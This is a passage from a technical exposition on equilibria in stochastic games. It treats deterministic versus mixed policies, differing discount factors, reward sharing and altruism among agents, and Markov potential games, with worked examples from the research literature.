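| Policy | Value to player 1 | Value to player 2 | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| always (1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| always (0, 1) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| alternate, starting with (1, 0) | 2.29 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
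| toss a fair coin every round | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Neither deterministic policy is an equilibrium, because player 1 can raise the lower value from 0 to 2 by mixing. Alternation avoids randomness, but it depends on the round number. Another schedule gives each round to whichever player has the lower discounted total so far. If γ is at least ½, this does as well as the coin, because both totals come to exactly half of what is available. If γ is below ½, the first round is worth more than all later rounds combined, so no fixed schedule can make the totals equal.

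For a given starting state, the pairs of values that the planner's policies produce fill a convex polygon when plotted, and each corner is achieved by a deterministic stationary policy. A weighted sum of the two values is linear, so it always reaches its maximum at a corner, but the lower of the two values can be largest partway along an edge. In the example, the polygon is the line segment from (4, 0) to (0, 4), and the lower value is largest at the midpoint.

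The same geometry limits how much randomness a planner needs. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers any objective that improves whenever one player's long-run average cost falls and nobody else's rises. With K players, an optimal policy mixes at most K deterministic policies. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that deterministic policies may not be enough for concave measures of fairness.

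Choosing the weights carefully doesn't avoid the problem. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this with three actions that pay (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With γ = ¾, always choosing (1, 1) gives each player 4, but mixing the other two actions equally gives each player 6. With weights of ½, the highest weighted sum of values is also 6, which is the most that the lower of the two values can reach. But two deterministic policies, always (3, 0) and always (0, 3), also reach that sum, and each leaves one player with nothing. A solver that maximises the weighted sum can therefore find the correct max-min value but return a policy that doesn't achieve it. The paper adds a regularisation term to the objective to recover the mixed policy.

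In an example adapted from White (1982), Roijers and colleagues use the same three rewards to show what a policy can gain by depending on time. Alternating between (3, 0) and (0, 3) gives the players 6.86 and 5.14, while always choosing (1, 1) gives them 4 each. Alternating is better for both players whenever γ is above ½.

When several players act at the same moment, they may also be unable to reproduce a planner's mixture by randomising independently. Suppose two players each choose left or right every round. The rewards are (1, 0) if both go left, (0, 1) if both go right, and (0, 0) otherwise. A planner can toss one fair coin per round to choose for both players, which gives each a value of 2. If the players toss separate fair coins, they both go left a quarter of the time and both go right a quarter of the time, so each gets a value of 1. No other independent mixture gives a higher minimum.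 The players do better by alternating between left and right together, which gives each at least 1.71.

Some objectives depend on what the players actually collect, not on their expected totals. For example, if a single coin toss before play starts decides between always (1, 0) and always (0, 1), both players have an expected total of 2, but one of them always ends up with 0. Memory can also help if the aim is to maximise the expected value of the lower total. In another example from Roijers and colleagues, the players arrive in the same state having collected either (5, 0) or (3, 3), and can then add (4, 4) or (0, 5). After (5, 0), it is better to add (0, 5), which makes the lower total 5 instead of 4. After (3, 3), it is better to add (4, 4), which makes the lower total 7 instead of 3. If the two histories are equally likely, a policy with memory achieves 6 on average, and a policy without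 memory achieves at most 5.5. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies objectives of this type and uses non-stationary policies because stationary ones can be far from optimal.

Some non-linear objectives don't require randomness. Squaring a weighted sum that is never negative doesn't change how players rank policies. If players maximise the higher of two values, some corner of the polygon is always optimal, so there is a deterministic optimum from any given starting state. But different starting states can require different policies. Suppose state A gives a reward of (1, 0) and state B gives (0, 1), and both lead to a third state where a player chooses between (1, 0) forever and (0, 1) forever. To maximise the higher value, the player should choose (1, 0) after A and (0, 1) after B, but no stationary policy can do this because it can't depend on which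 state came before.

### Different discount factors

A weighted sum of values also does not behave like a single value when the players have different discount factors. Player i's reward after t rounds has weight wᵢγᵢᵗ, so the weights of more patient players grow over time relative to those of the others.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example with two objectives and one state. Each day, an agent either plays, for a reward of 0.5 with discount factor 0.5, or works, for a reward of 0.3 with discount factor 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals:

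| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| always play | 1.00 |
| always work | 3.00 |
| play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

On day t, playing adds 0.5 × 0.5ᵗ and working adds 0.3 × 0.9ᵗ. Playing adds more only on day 0, so the best plan is to play once and work from then on. This plan is deterministic, but it isn't stationary, since it takes different actions in the same state. No stationary policy achieves more than 3, even with mixing.

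If the agent makes a new plan each morning and resets both weights, every day is day 0 again, so the agent always plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The total is 1, the lowest in the table.

Different discount factors have a similar effect in the keep-or-send game. Let player 1's discount factor be ½ and player 2's ¾, and suppose both players maximise the sum of their two values, measured at the start. A unit of reward to player 1 counts as much as a unit to player 2 in round 0, two thirds as much in round 1 and about 9% as much in round 6. If play starts in state 2, the sum is largest when player 1 always sends and player 2 keeps for the first six rounds and then always sends. The sum is then 10.11, compared with 10 if player 2 always keeps.

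The players still have a deterministic equilibrium in this case, because the planner's optimum splits as before once the state includes the round number. However, it isn't a Markov perfect equilibrium of the original two-state game, and the expanded state can take infinitely many values. Pitis proposes a different expansion of the state, which needs one extra parameter per objective.

Pitis also proved that, in general, no choice of weights can solve the problem. The theorem considers ways of combining several preferences into one that meet these requirements:

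- the combined preference ranks uncertain outcomes by expected utility;
- if every individual is indifferent between two plans, so is the combined preference;
- today's ranking of plans for tomorrow agrees with tomorrow's ranking of them.

By a theorem of Harsanyi, the first two requirements force the combined value to be a weighted sum of the individual values, plus a constant. The third means that the combined value also has a discount factor of its own, say γ_c. Now compare two plans for tomorrow between which player 2 is indifferent, but whose values to player 1 differ by x. From today's point of view, the combined values of the plans differ by w₁γ₁x according to the weighted sum, and by γ_c w₁x according to the combined discount factor. So γ_c must equal γ₁, as long as w₁ is not zero. The same argument with the players swapped shows that γ_c must equal γ₂. All three requirements can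 therefore hold only if the players' discount factors are equal. (Pitis's formal statement adds technical conditions that guarantee enough different plans to compare and give every individual some influence.)

For a single planner with finitely many states and actions, the drift in the weights eventually stops mattering, and some optimal policy is stationary from a certain round on. The same is true of finite zero-sum games in which player 1 maximises and player 2 minimises a weighted sum of totals with different discount factors, provided the players move one at a time. These games have optimal deterministic policies that depend on the state and the round, and become stationary after some round. But when the players move simultaneously, some finite games have no optimal policy that ever becomes stationary. Similar non-stationary behaviour can also arise in finite non-zero-sum games, even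 when the players move one at a time.

### Equilibria that fall short of the optimum

The theorem guarantees that one equilibrium is optimal, but others may be far worse. Yongacoglu and colleagues give a repeated game with two players and two actions. Converted from costs to rewards, and with their free parameter set to 10, both players receive:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
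| Player 1 chooses A | −10 | −11 |
| Player 1 chooses B | −11 | 10 |

If both always choose B, they get 10 a round, worth 40 with γ = ¾. If both always choose A, they get −10 a round, worth −40. But a player who switches to B alone gets −11, so always choosing A is also a Markov perfect equilibrium. Replacing 10 with a larger number a makes the gap between the two equilibria, 2a/(1 − γ), as large as one likes. In a third equilibrium, worth slightly less than −40, each player chooses B with probability 1/22.

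All three equilibria pass the one-step test, but checking whether an equilibrium is optimal requires testing joint actions as well. If both players switch from A to B for one round and then go back to A, the result is worth 10 + ¾ × (−40) = −20, which is better than the −40 from staying with A. If no joint action in any state has a positive one-step gain, the joint policy satisfies the planner's equation and is optimal. Testing joint actions takes more work because there are more of them. With five players and four actions each, a state has 20 individual actions but 1,024 joint actions.

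Even a small game can have many equilibria of different quality. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) describes two players who each try to join one of two networks every round, and occasionally end up in the other one. Each receives 2 when both are in network 1, 1 when both are in network 2, and 0 when they are in different networks. The state records which network each player is in, so there are four states. The game has 13 deterministic equilibria in which any change of policy by one player makes that player strictly worse off. When the players learned by gradually adjusting their policies to increase their reward, different starting policies led to equilibria with different total rewards.

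### When players pick different optima

Players can also fail to play optimally when they all know the optimal values. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a one-round game in which two players choose between the same two actions. They receive 2 each if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one, so there are two optimal joint actions. If each player separately picks an optimal joint action and plays their part of it, they may pick different ones and both get 0. If the game is repeated forever with γ = ¾ and they make this mistake in every round, each gets a discounted total of 0 instead of 8.

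Garrido-Merchán describes this as a limit of treating a common-reward game as a one-player problem. The reduction preserves the optimal value but not the information about which optimal joint action each player will select. The proof above avoids the problem because the planner picks one joint action d(s) and assigns each player their part of it.

Players can also coordinate by agreeing on a rule for breaking ties. They can list the joint actions in a fixed order and always use the first one that reaches the maximum. They need to agree on the list and compute values accurately enough that rounding errors don't make them find different ties.

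Players who learn separately can't rely on such a rule. In the game with actions A and B, suppose one player starts with A and the other with B, and both switch to a best response in every round. They then swap actions forever and never coordinate. Yongacoglu and colleagues prevent such cycles by having players sometimes keep their current policy even when another would be better. In their learning method, players also experiment more when their results are worse than their recent best. With suitable settings, the players follow an optimal joint policy with high probability in the long run, although each sees only the state and their own actions and costs.

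For games with a fixed last round, Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the action values in each state and treat them as the payoffs of a one-round game. The players then revise their actions using a rule that usually favours better actions but allows occasional mistakes. Under one such rule, if all players have the same reward, only optimal joint policies keep a positive long-run probability as mistakes become rare.

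## Games with no deterministic equilibrium, and players with different weights

If a finite stochastic game has no deterministic equilibrium, best responses must cycle. At any deterministic joint policy, some player can gain by switching to a deterministic best response. The new joint policy is also deterministic, so some player can gain again. Because there are only finitely many deterministic joint policies, these switches eventually return the players to one they have already used.

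### The circle in the keep-or-send game

The keep-or-send game has four deterministic joint policies, and the circle of switches includes all of them. The values below are for the player who switches, starting from the state where that player chooses.

| Player 1 in state 1 | Player 2 in state 2 | Who gains by switching | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sends | keeps | player 2, by sending | 4 | 5.14 |
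| sends | sends | player 1, by keeping | 0 | 4 |
| keeps | sends | player 2, by keeping | 0 | 4 |
| keeps | keeps | player 1, by sending | 4 | 9 |

Each switch leads to the next row, and the last one leads back to the first. If player 1 always sends, player 2 gives up the reward of 1 to collect another 3. If player 2 always sends too, player 1 never earns anything and does better by keeping. Player 2 then gets nothing in state 1, so player 2 does better by keeping in state 2. But this makes state 2 worth 12 to player 1, who goes back to sending. In every row, the other player is already playing a best response.

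Zinkevich and colleagues use the name NoSDE (pronounced "nasty") for games with no deterministic stationary equilibrium that have two players, two states, at most two actions per player in each state, and deterministic transitions, with only one player choosing at a time. Every NoSDE game has exactly one stationary equilibrium.

A cycle of best responses does not prove that a game has no deterministic equilibrium. Suppose the players of matching pennies can also stay at home, and each receives 2 if both do so and 0 if only one does. If both start by playing a coin, best responses still cycle, because staying at home alone gives 0 and winning the coin game gives 1. But both staying at home is a deterministic equilibrium that the cycle never reaches. To prove that a game has no deterministic equilibrium, one has to show that at every deterministic joint policy some player can gain by changing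 policy, as in the table.

### Mixing without bluffing

In matching pennies, the players choose at the same time and a player whose choice is predictable loses, so both randomise. If player 2 could see player 1's coin first, player 2 would win every round without randomising.

No player in the keep-or-send game has anything to hide in this way. Only one player has a choice in each state, and everyone sees the state and all past actions, so Zinkevich and colleagues find it surprising that the game needs randomness. It wouldn't need randomness if it had a last round. Chen, He and colleagues (2019) note in *Does randomization matter in dynamic games?* that every finite game in which players move one at a time and see everything has a deterministic subgame-perfect equilibrium, which can be found by working backwards. In the keep-or-send game, the choices found earlier by this method go through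 the same cycle once as the number of rounds left rises from one to five. The method can't be used without a last round because it has to start there.

In the stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12, and each player's mixing makes the other indifferent between sending and keeping. In state 2, keeping is worth 4 to player 2. Sending play back to state 1 is worth 4.5 if player 1 sends on that next visit and 3 if player 1 keeps. Since player 1 sends with probability 2/3, the average is also 4. Player 1 can randomize in full view of player 2, as long as player 2 has already chosen.

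In two-player zero-sum games with one mover at a time, an indifferent player can pick one of the equally good actions and always use it. Chen and colleagues proved that replacing each mixture in a mixed subgame-perfect equilibrium of such a game with one of its actions gives another subgame-perfect equilibrium with the same payoffs. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, an action that makes no difference to the mover makes no difference to the opponent either. This is not true in the keep-or-send game, where player 2 gets 4 from either action in state 2, but player 1 gets 7 if player 2 keeps and 3 if player 2 sends. If player 2 settles on one action, player 1 is no longer indifferent, and the cycle of best responses starts again.

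Players who can follow a clock don't need to randomise. Zinkevich and colleagues define a cyclic equilibrium as one in which the players work through a fixed list of stationary policies and then start again. The keep-or-send game has a deterministic one with a cycle of five rounds:

| Round of the cycle | Player 1, if play is in state 1 | Player 2, if play is in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | keep | keep |
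| 3 | keep | send |
| 4 | send | send |
| 5 | send | keep |

The decision with the smallest margin is player 1's in round 1, where keeping is worth 5.19 and sending is worth 5.13. So this game has deterministic equilibria and a stationary equilibrium, but no equilibrium that is both deterministic and stationary.

### When each player has their own weights

If all players maximise the same weighted sum of rewards, a deterministic equilibrium always exists. It is tempting to expect the same when each player maximises a weighted sum with weights of their own. Player i's new reward is then

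wᵢ₁r₁ + wᵢ₂r₂ + … + wᵢₙrₙ,

where wᵢⱼ is the weight that player i puts on player j's reward. But this only replaces one set of rewards with another. The result is an ordinary stochastic game, and Fink's theorem, which *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) restates, guarantees it a stationary equilibrium only if players may randomise. Players who put a weight of 1 on their own reward and 0 on everyone else's, for example, are simply playing the original game.

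Each player i has a list of weights (wᵢ₁, …, wᵢₙ). The weights guarantee a deterministic equilibrium in every finite stochastic game if and only if all the lists with at least one nonzero weight are positive multiples of one another.

If the nonzero lists of weights are positive multiples of one another, the players with those lists all rank joint policies by the same weighted sum. The planner's deterministic optimum for that sum is an equilibrium, since these players can't increase the sum by changing policy and players whose weights are all zero gain nothing from any change.

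For the other direction, take two players i and j whose lists are not all zero and are not positive multiples of each other. Put them in a one-state game in which each shows heads or tails, and give everyone else a single dummy action. Let m be 1 if the two sides match and −1 if they differ. If neither list is a multiple of the other, we can choose the original rewards so that player i's weighted sum is m and player j's is −m, because for each outcome these are two independent linear equations in the rewards. If player j's list is −c times player i's, with c positive, we choose rewards that make player i's sum m, which makes player j's −cm. In both cases, player i wants to match and player j wants to differ, so there is no deterministic equilibrium.

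Suppose two players each maximise (1 − a) times their own reward plus a times the other's, with a between 0 and 1/2. Their lists of weights are (1 − a, a) and (a, 1 − a), which are multiples of each other only when a is 1/2. For every smaller a, matching pennies has no deterministic equilibrium. Each player's reward in that game is minus the other's, so the weighted reward is the original times 1 − 2a, a positive factor that leaves every best response unchanged. At a = 1/2, all weighted rewards in the game are zero and every joint policy is an equilibrium.

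### How much sharing the keep-or-send game needs

The keep-or-send game has a deterministic equilibrium once a reaches 2/23 (about 0.087), a much lower threshold. Applying the one-step test to the four deterministic joint policies shows this. Both players have the same discount factor, so the gain from a one-step change is (1 − a) times the chooser's own gain plus a times the other player's.

| Joint policy (player 1, player 2) | One-step change | Gain to the chooser | Gain to the other | Weighted gain | Positive when |
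|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| send, keep | player 1 keeps | −1.25 | −1.5 | −1.25 − 0.25a | never |
| send, keep | player 2 sends | 0.5 | −5.25 | 0.5 − 5.75a | a < 2/23 |
| send, send | player 1 keeps | 1 | −12/7 | 1 − 19a/7 | a < 7/19 |
| send, send | player 2 keeps | −2/7 | 3 | (23a − 2)/7 | a > 2/23 |
| keep, send | player 2 keeps | 1 | 2.25 | 1 + 1.25a | always |
| keep, keep | player 1 sends | 5 | 6 | 5 + a | always |

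Neither of the two joint policies in which player 1 keeps is an equilibrium for any a. Both players sending is never an equilibrium either, because player 1 gains by keeping when a is below 7/19 (about 0.37), and player 2 gains by keeping when a is above 2/23. The remaining joint policy, in which player 1 sends and player 2 keeps, is an equilibrium exactly when a is at least 2/23.

The number was the same when both players maximised a common sum with weight w on player 1's reward. Player 1 sends in either case, so only player 2's weight on player 1's reward matters.

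The table also covers the case where player 1 puts a weight of a₁ on player 2's reward and player 2 puts a different weight, a₂, on player 1's. The game has no deterministic equilibrium exactly when a₁ is below 7/19 and a₂ is below 2/23. A deterministic equilibrium therefore exists even if player 1 is completely selfish, as long as a₂ is at least 2/23. If player 2 is completely selfish instead, a₁ must be at least 7/19, and both players send in the resulting equilibrium.

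Below the threshold, when both share equally, the equilibrium probabilities of sending are

(4 + 5a)/(6 − 18a) for player 1 and (5 + a)/(12 − 18a) for player 2.

With a = 0.05, player 1 sends with probability 0.83 instead of 0.67, and player 2 with probability 0.45 instead of 0.42. Player 2 now cares about player 1 but sends more often, which hurts player 1. This happens because player 2's probability has to keep player 1 indifferent. Sharing makes sending more attractive to player 1, so player 2 has to send more often to offset this. Player 2's probability climbs to almost 0.49 as a approaches 2/23, then drops to zero above that value.

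Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure the same kind of threshold on another scale. They add α times everyone's total reward to each player's reward. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest total is a deterministic equilibrium. For two players, this corresponds to a = α/(1 + 2α). In the keep-or-send game, player 1 sending and player 2 keeping also gives the highest total, so the level is 2/19, or about 0.105. In matching pennies, the total is always zero, so no α creates a deterministic equilibrium and the level is infinite.

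### One altruist among egoists

Adding a player who cares about everyone can even leave a game without a deterministic equilibrium. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, by Hoefer and Skopalik, gives an example with four players who each choose one of two identical resources, such as two roads. The delay on a resource is 4, 8, 9 or 11 when one, two, three or four players use it. Three of the players minimise their own delay, and the fourth minimises the total delay of all four.

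If the players split two and two, the total delay is 4 × 8 = 32. The altruist then moves, because a three-one split lowers the total to 3 × 9 + 4 = 31. But an egoist on the crowded resource can then cut their delay from 9 to 8 by moving to the other one. This restores the even split, and the altruist wants to move again. Having all four on one resource isn't stable either, since an egoist can cut their delay from 11 to 4 by moving. With four egoists, the even split would be an equilibrium, and with four altruists, the three-one split would be. If the players repeat this game every round, it is a stochastic game with one state and no deterministic Markov perfect equilibrium.

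In a congestion game, the delay on each resource depends only on how many players use it. Hoefer and Skopalik show that these games still have a deterministic equilibrium if all players are equally altruistic. If players differ in how altruistic they are, deciding whether one exists can be NP-hard, even when every player uses just one resource. But if delays grow linearly with the number of users, any mixture of altruists and egoists has a deterministic equilibrium.

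This exception depends on each altruist treating all the others alike. In *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, Bilò (2013) lets each player put a separate non-negative weight on each other player's cost. With straight-line delays, a deterministic equilibrium always exists if every player puts a weight of 1 on their own cost and at most 1 on anyone else's, and any two players put equal weight on each other's costs. Bilò also found two three-player games with no deterministic equilibrium. In one, any two players put equal weight on each other's costs, but one player puts no weight on their own. In the other, every player puts a weight of 1 on their own cost, but some pairs put unequal weights on each other's. A two-player game can't provide such an example because each player has only one other player to care about.

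These results don't contradict the condition on weights given above, because that condition concerns all stochastic games at once. Within a narrower class, the structure of the game can guarantee a deterministic equilibrium even when the weights do not.

### Sharing rewards in social dilemmas

Researchers use player-specific weights mostly to make cooperation pay. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study contracts in which each of n players keeps a proportion s of their reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

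new reward of player i = s rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards).

With two players, s is 1 − a. The self-interest level is the largest s at which cooperation is still worthwhile. In a prisoner's dilemma where a player can either defect and receive 1 or cooperate and give the other player 3, defecting gains the player s and loses 3(1 − s). These are equal at s = 3/4, so the self-interest level is 3/4. If s is lower, cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

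A suitable s always exists in their one-round games, where each player either cooperates or defects, because their definition of a social dilemma requires that cooperating raise the total reward whatever the others do. At s = 1/n every player receives an equal share of the total, so cooperating is a dominant action, meaning that it is best against any actions by the others. The contract therefore guarantees a deterministic equilibrium, which is stronger than usual because no player has to predict what the others will do. Matching pennies isn't a social dilemma in this sense because its total reward never changes.

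Dominance can require much more sharing than equilibrium does. In the keep-or-send game, the players can keep up to 21/23 of their rewards, about 91%, and still have a deterministic equilibrium. But sending is player 1's best response to every stationary policy of player 2 only when a is at least 7/19, which means the players keep at most 63% of their rewards.

Who shares with whom can also matter. In a three-player version of the dilemma, each player's cooperation gives 3 to the next player in a ring and nothing to the third. Equal sharing works only if everyone keeps at most 3/5 of their own reward, because half of what they give away goes to someone whose action doesn't affect them. If each player shares only with the one who can help them, they can keep 3/4. With ten players in the ring, each can keep only 1/4 under equal sharing but still 3/4 under targeted sharing.

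When a game has several good equilibria, equal sharing may not be enough for the players to coordinate on one. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which the total reward is highest when exactly two players cooperate. If everyone keeps 3/5 of their reward, all three ways of doing this are deterministic equilibria, but the players still don't know which of them should defect. To make one of the three dominant, they have to agree on it in advance and share unequally.

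For games with many rounds, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate the level by experiment. They started with AI agents that had learned to be selfish in simulated worlds, then gradually lowered s as they trained them further. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which grow back more slowly the fewer are left and never grow back in a patch picked bare. The group's average total was 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29, so the estimated level is between 0.29 and 0.33. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, it is between 0.25 and 0.29. In a recorded Clean Up run after training with shared rewards, one agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its reward came from its share of what the others picked.

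These estimates don't prove that an equilibrium exists, deterministic or otherwise. Each is based on five training runs, and the agents see only part of the state and use neural networks with memory, so their policies aren't stationary in the sense used here. The estimates also depend on where training starts. Agents that had practised alone and never learned to compete cooperated at values of s slightly above the estimated level. Theory covers only the case s = 1/7, where all seven agents maximise the same average. A deterministic equilibrium would then exist if the agents could see the whole state and the game had finitely many states and actions.

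### Ethical rewards and several objectives

Weights can also combine different goals of the same player. Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, in *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies*, give each agent an individual reward, for example for reaching its destination, and an ethical reward, for example for stopping to rescue someone from drowning. Each agent maximises

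individual reward + w × ethical reward,

with the same w for all. This looks like a common weighted sum, but it isn't one, because each agent adds up its own two rewards and ignores everyone else's. Suppose the individual rewards are those of matching pennies and the ethical rewards are always zero. Whatever w is, the agents are still playing matching pennies.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore need to assume further that every agent has a policy that is ethically best whatever the others do, and that also brings the agent at least as much individual reward as any other ethical policy. They then prove that with a large enough w, each agent in every equilibrium puts ethics first and pursues its own goal as far as ethics allows. The proof compares deterministic policies, of which there are finitely many, so some finite w is large enough for all of them.

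One of these equilibria is deterministic because of dominance, not the weights. If a mixed policy is a best response whatever the others do, the actions it mixes in each state must be equally good whatever they do. The agent can therefore pick any one of those actions in each state and do just as well.

*Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) considers players who each have several rewards and may not have decided how to weigh them. In a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, no player can improve one of their rewards without reducing another while the other players' policies stay fixed. If each player fixes weights for their rewards, the game becomes an ordinary one with a single reward per player. Lin and colleagues proved that the Pareto-Nash equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of at least one such game with positive weights.

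Their existence theorem covers games with a fixed last round and a given starting state, and it allows policies that randomise and depend on the round. It doesn't guarantee a deterministic equilibrium. With one objective per player, a Pareto-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, so matching pennies is again an example with no deterministic equilibrium.

A deterministic Pareto-Nash equilibrium must exist when every player's objectives are the rewards of all the players. Since the players have the same objectives, giving them all the same positive weights produces a common weighted sum. The planner's optimum for this sum picks one joint action for each state and round, and it is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium by the theorem of Lin and colleagues. This argument requires the definition to leave the weights open, so existence is no longer guaranteed if the players have different fixed weights.

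Lin and colleagues measure how far a joint policy is from equilibrium by the largest amount that a player can gain on all objectives at once. This measure can be zero even when the joint policy is not a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, because a policy can be optimal for weights that include zeros and still be dominated. Suppose a single player chooses between the rewards (0, 0) and (1, 0). Choosing (0, 0) is optimal if all the weight is on the second objective, and the measure is zero because the player cannot gain on both objectives. But (1, 0) is better on the first objective and no worse on the second.

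Players who combine their expected totals in a non-linear way may have no equilibrium. Lin and colleagues give an example with two players, one state and one round, in which each player's satisfaction is a continuous function that rises with both of their objectives. Whatever policies the players choose, including randomised ones, one of them can gain by changing policy.

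## Other structures that guarantee a deterministic equilibrium

A game whose players don't share a reward still has a deterministic equilibrium if it has one of a few other structures. The most studied is a potential function, a single number that rises whenever a player gains by switching policy. Profitable switches therefore can't lead back to the policies the players started with, unlike in the keep-or-send game.

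### Markov potential games

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, call a stochastic game a Markov potential game if, for each starting state s, some function Φ_s of the joint policy satisfies

Φ_s(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ_s(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every player i and all policies. Equivalently, each player's value is Φ_s plus a term that depends only on the other players' policies. When all players have the same reward, their common value is the potential and the extra term is zero.

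The potential can be highest when every player does worse than they could. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player either defects and receives 1 or cooperates and gives the other player 3. If the players defect with probabilities d₁ and d₂ and γ = ¾, player 1's value is 4d₁ + 12(1 − d₂), and player 2's has the same form. The potential is 4(d₁ + d₂), which is highest when both defect. Each player then gets 4, although each would get 12 if both cooperated.

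In a weighted Markov potential game, the change in Φ_s equals wᵢ times the change in player i's value, where wᵢ is a fixed positive number. Multiplying each player i's rewards by wᵢ turns the game into an ordinary Markov potential game without changing any best response. In an ordinal Markov potential game, the change in Φ_s only needs to have the same sign as the change in player i's value.

To prove that a Markov potential game has a deterministic equilibrium, we draw the start state s from a distribution that gives every state positive probability, and let Φ be the average of Φ_s over that distribution. Φ is continuous because we can get from any joint policy to any other by changing one player's policy at a time, and each change alters Φ by the same amount as that player's average value. So some joint policy π* maximises Φ.

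1. π* is a Markov perfect equilibrium. If player i could gain from some state, switching to a policy that is best from every state would raise player i's average value, and Φ with it.
2. Replace player 1's policy with a deterministic best response from every state. Player 1's old policy was already a best response, so player 1's values don't change. Therefore Φ doesn't change either, and the new joint policy still maximises it. By step 1, it is an equilibrium too.
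3. Do the same for player 2, then player 3, and so on. The other players' values may change along the way, but Φ stays at its maximum. After the last replacement, every policy is deterministic.

In the keep-or-send game, step 2 would fail because replacing one player's mixture removes the other's reason to mix. The proof by Leonardos and colleagues assumes that one joint policy maximises Φ_s from every state at once. Averaging over starting states avoids that assumption.

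A shorter proof starts with a policy that has the highest Φ among the finitely many deterministic joint policies. If a player could gain by deviating, that player could do so with a deterministic best response, which would give a deterministic joint policy with a higher Φ, which is impossible. This proof uses only the sign of each change, so it covers ordinal potentials, and it needs the potential to be defined only on deterministic policies.

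### Why the rewards in each state can mislead

Checking whether the rewards in each state form a one-round potential game does not settle whether the whole stochastic game has a potential. Leonardos and colleagues give an example where every state passes this check but the whole game has no potential, and another where the whole game has a potential although some state fails.

In one of them, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 0 in state 0, whatever they do, and in state 1 it is the other way round. Each player picks heads or tails. Play stays in the same state if the picks match and moves to the other state if they differ. Rewards that ignore the players' actions are trivially a potential game. But suppose the chance that state 0 comes next is x from state 0 and y from state 1. The difference D between player 1's values from the two states satisfies D = 2 + γ(x − y)D, so

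D = 2/(1 − γ(x − y)),

which is positive under every joint policy. Player 1 therefore always wants state 0 next, and player 2 always wants state 1, because their rewards add up to 2 in every round. They are playing matching pennies over the next state, so no deterministic equilibrium exists. In the only stationary equilibrium, both toss fair coins. With γ = ¾, each player's value is 5 from the state that pays them and 3 from the other.

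In the opposite case, the players start in a state where they do play matching pennies for a reward of 1. In the next round, each receives what the other got, divided by γ. With γ = ¾, the winner gets 1 and then loses 4/3, for a total discounted reward of 1 − ¾ × 4/3 = 0. Play then moves to a state with an ordinary potential game and returns to matching pennies with a probability that neither player can influence. Matching pennies is zero-sum on its own, but here its result doesn't matter to either player, and the game as a whole has a potential.

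### How to check for a potential

Suppose two players switch policies one after the other, then switch back in the same order, while the other players keep theirs fixed. Each switch changes the switching player's value by the same amount as it changes an exact potential. The potential ends at its starting value, so the four changes in value must sum to zero. An exact potential exists if and only if this holds for every such circuit.

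The following game passes the test on rewards but fails it on values. Two players each pick A or B. If both pick A, player 1 gets 2, player 2 gets 1, and they play again. If both pick B, player 1 gets 1, player 2 gets 2, and the game ends. If they pick differently, both get nothing and the game ends. With γ = ¾, if both always pick A, the game is worth 8 to player 1 and 4 to player 2.

| Switch, starting from both picking A | Change in the switcher's reward | Change in the switcher's value |
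|---|---|---|
| player 1 to B | −2 | −8 |
| player 2 to B | 2 | 2 |
| player 1 back to A | −1 | −1 |
| player 2 back to A | 1 | 4 |
| Sum | 0 | −3 |

So this game is not a Markov potential game, although the players want to coordinate and both ways of doing so are deterministic equilibria. If we multiply player 1's changes by 2 and player 2's by 3, the last column becomes −16 + 6 − 2 + 12 = 0, so a weighted potential exists on the deterministic policies, which is enough to guarantee a deterministic equilibrium. But these weights don't give a weighted potential on mixed policies. If each player switches between always playing B and flipping a fair coin, the changes add up to −0.923 for player 1 and 0.923 for player 2, and these cancel only if the weights are equal.

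*Private Markovian Equilibrium in Stackelberg Markov Games for Smart Grid Demand Response* (2025) considers games with a fixed last round and states the potential condition only for deterministic policies, because that version is easier to verify. The restriction loses no generality in these games. Play visits each combination of state and round at most once, so the value of a mixed policy is an average of the values of deterministic ones. This averaging argument fails for stationary policies in an endless game, because play returns to the same states.

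Even the deterministic check is impractical for games of moderate size. With two players, three actions each and ten states, checking the rewards involves only 40 independent circuits, four per state, while checking the deterministic policies involves about 3.5 billion. People therefore look for conditions on the rules of the game that imply a potential.

Suppose the rewards in each state have a potential φ, so that rᵢ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + uᵢ(s, a₋ᵢ). Player i's value is then the discounted sum of φ, which everyone shares, plus the discounted sum of uᵢ. Player i can't change uᵢ within a round, but can change which states come later, and with them the later values of uᵢ. The game has a potential if something blocks that route:

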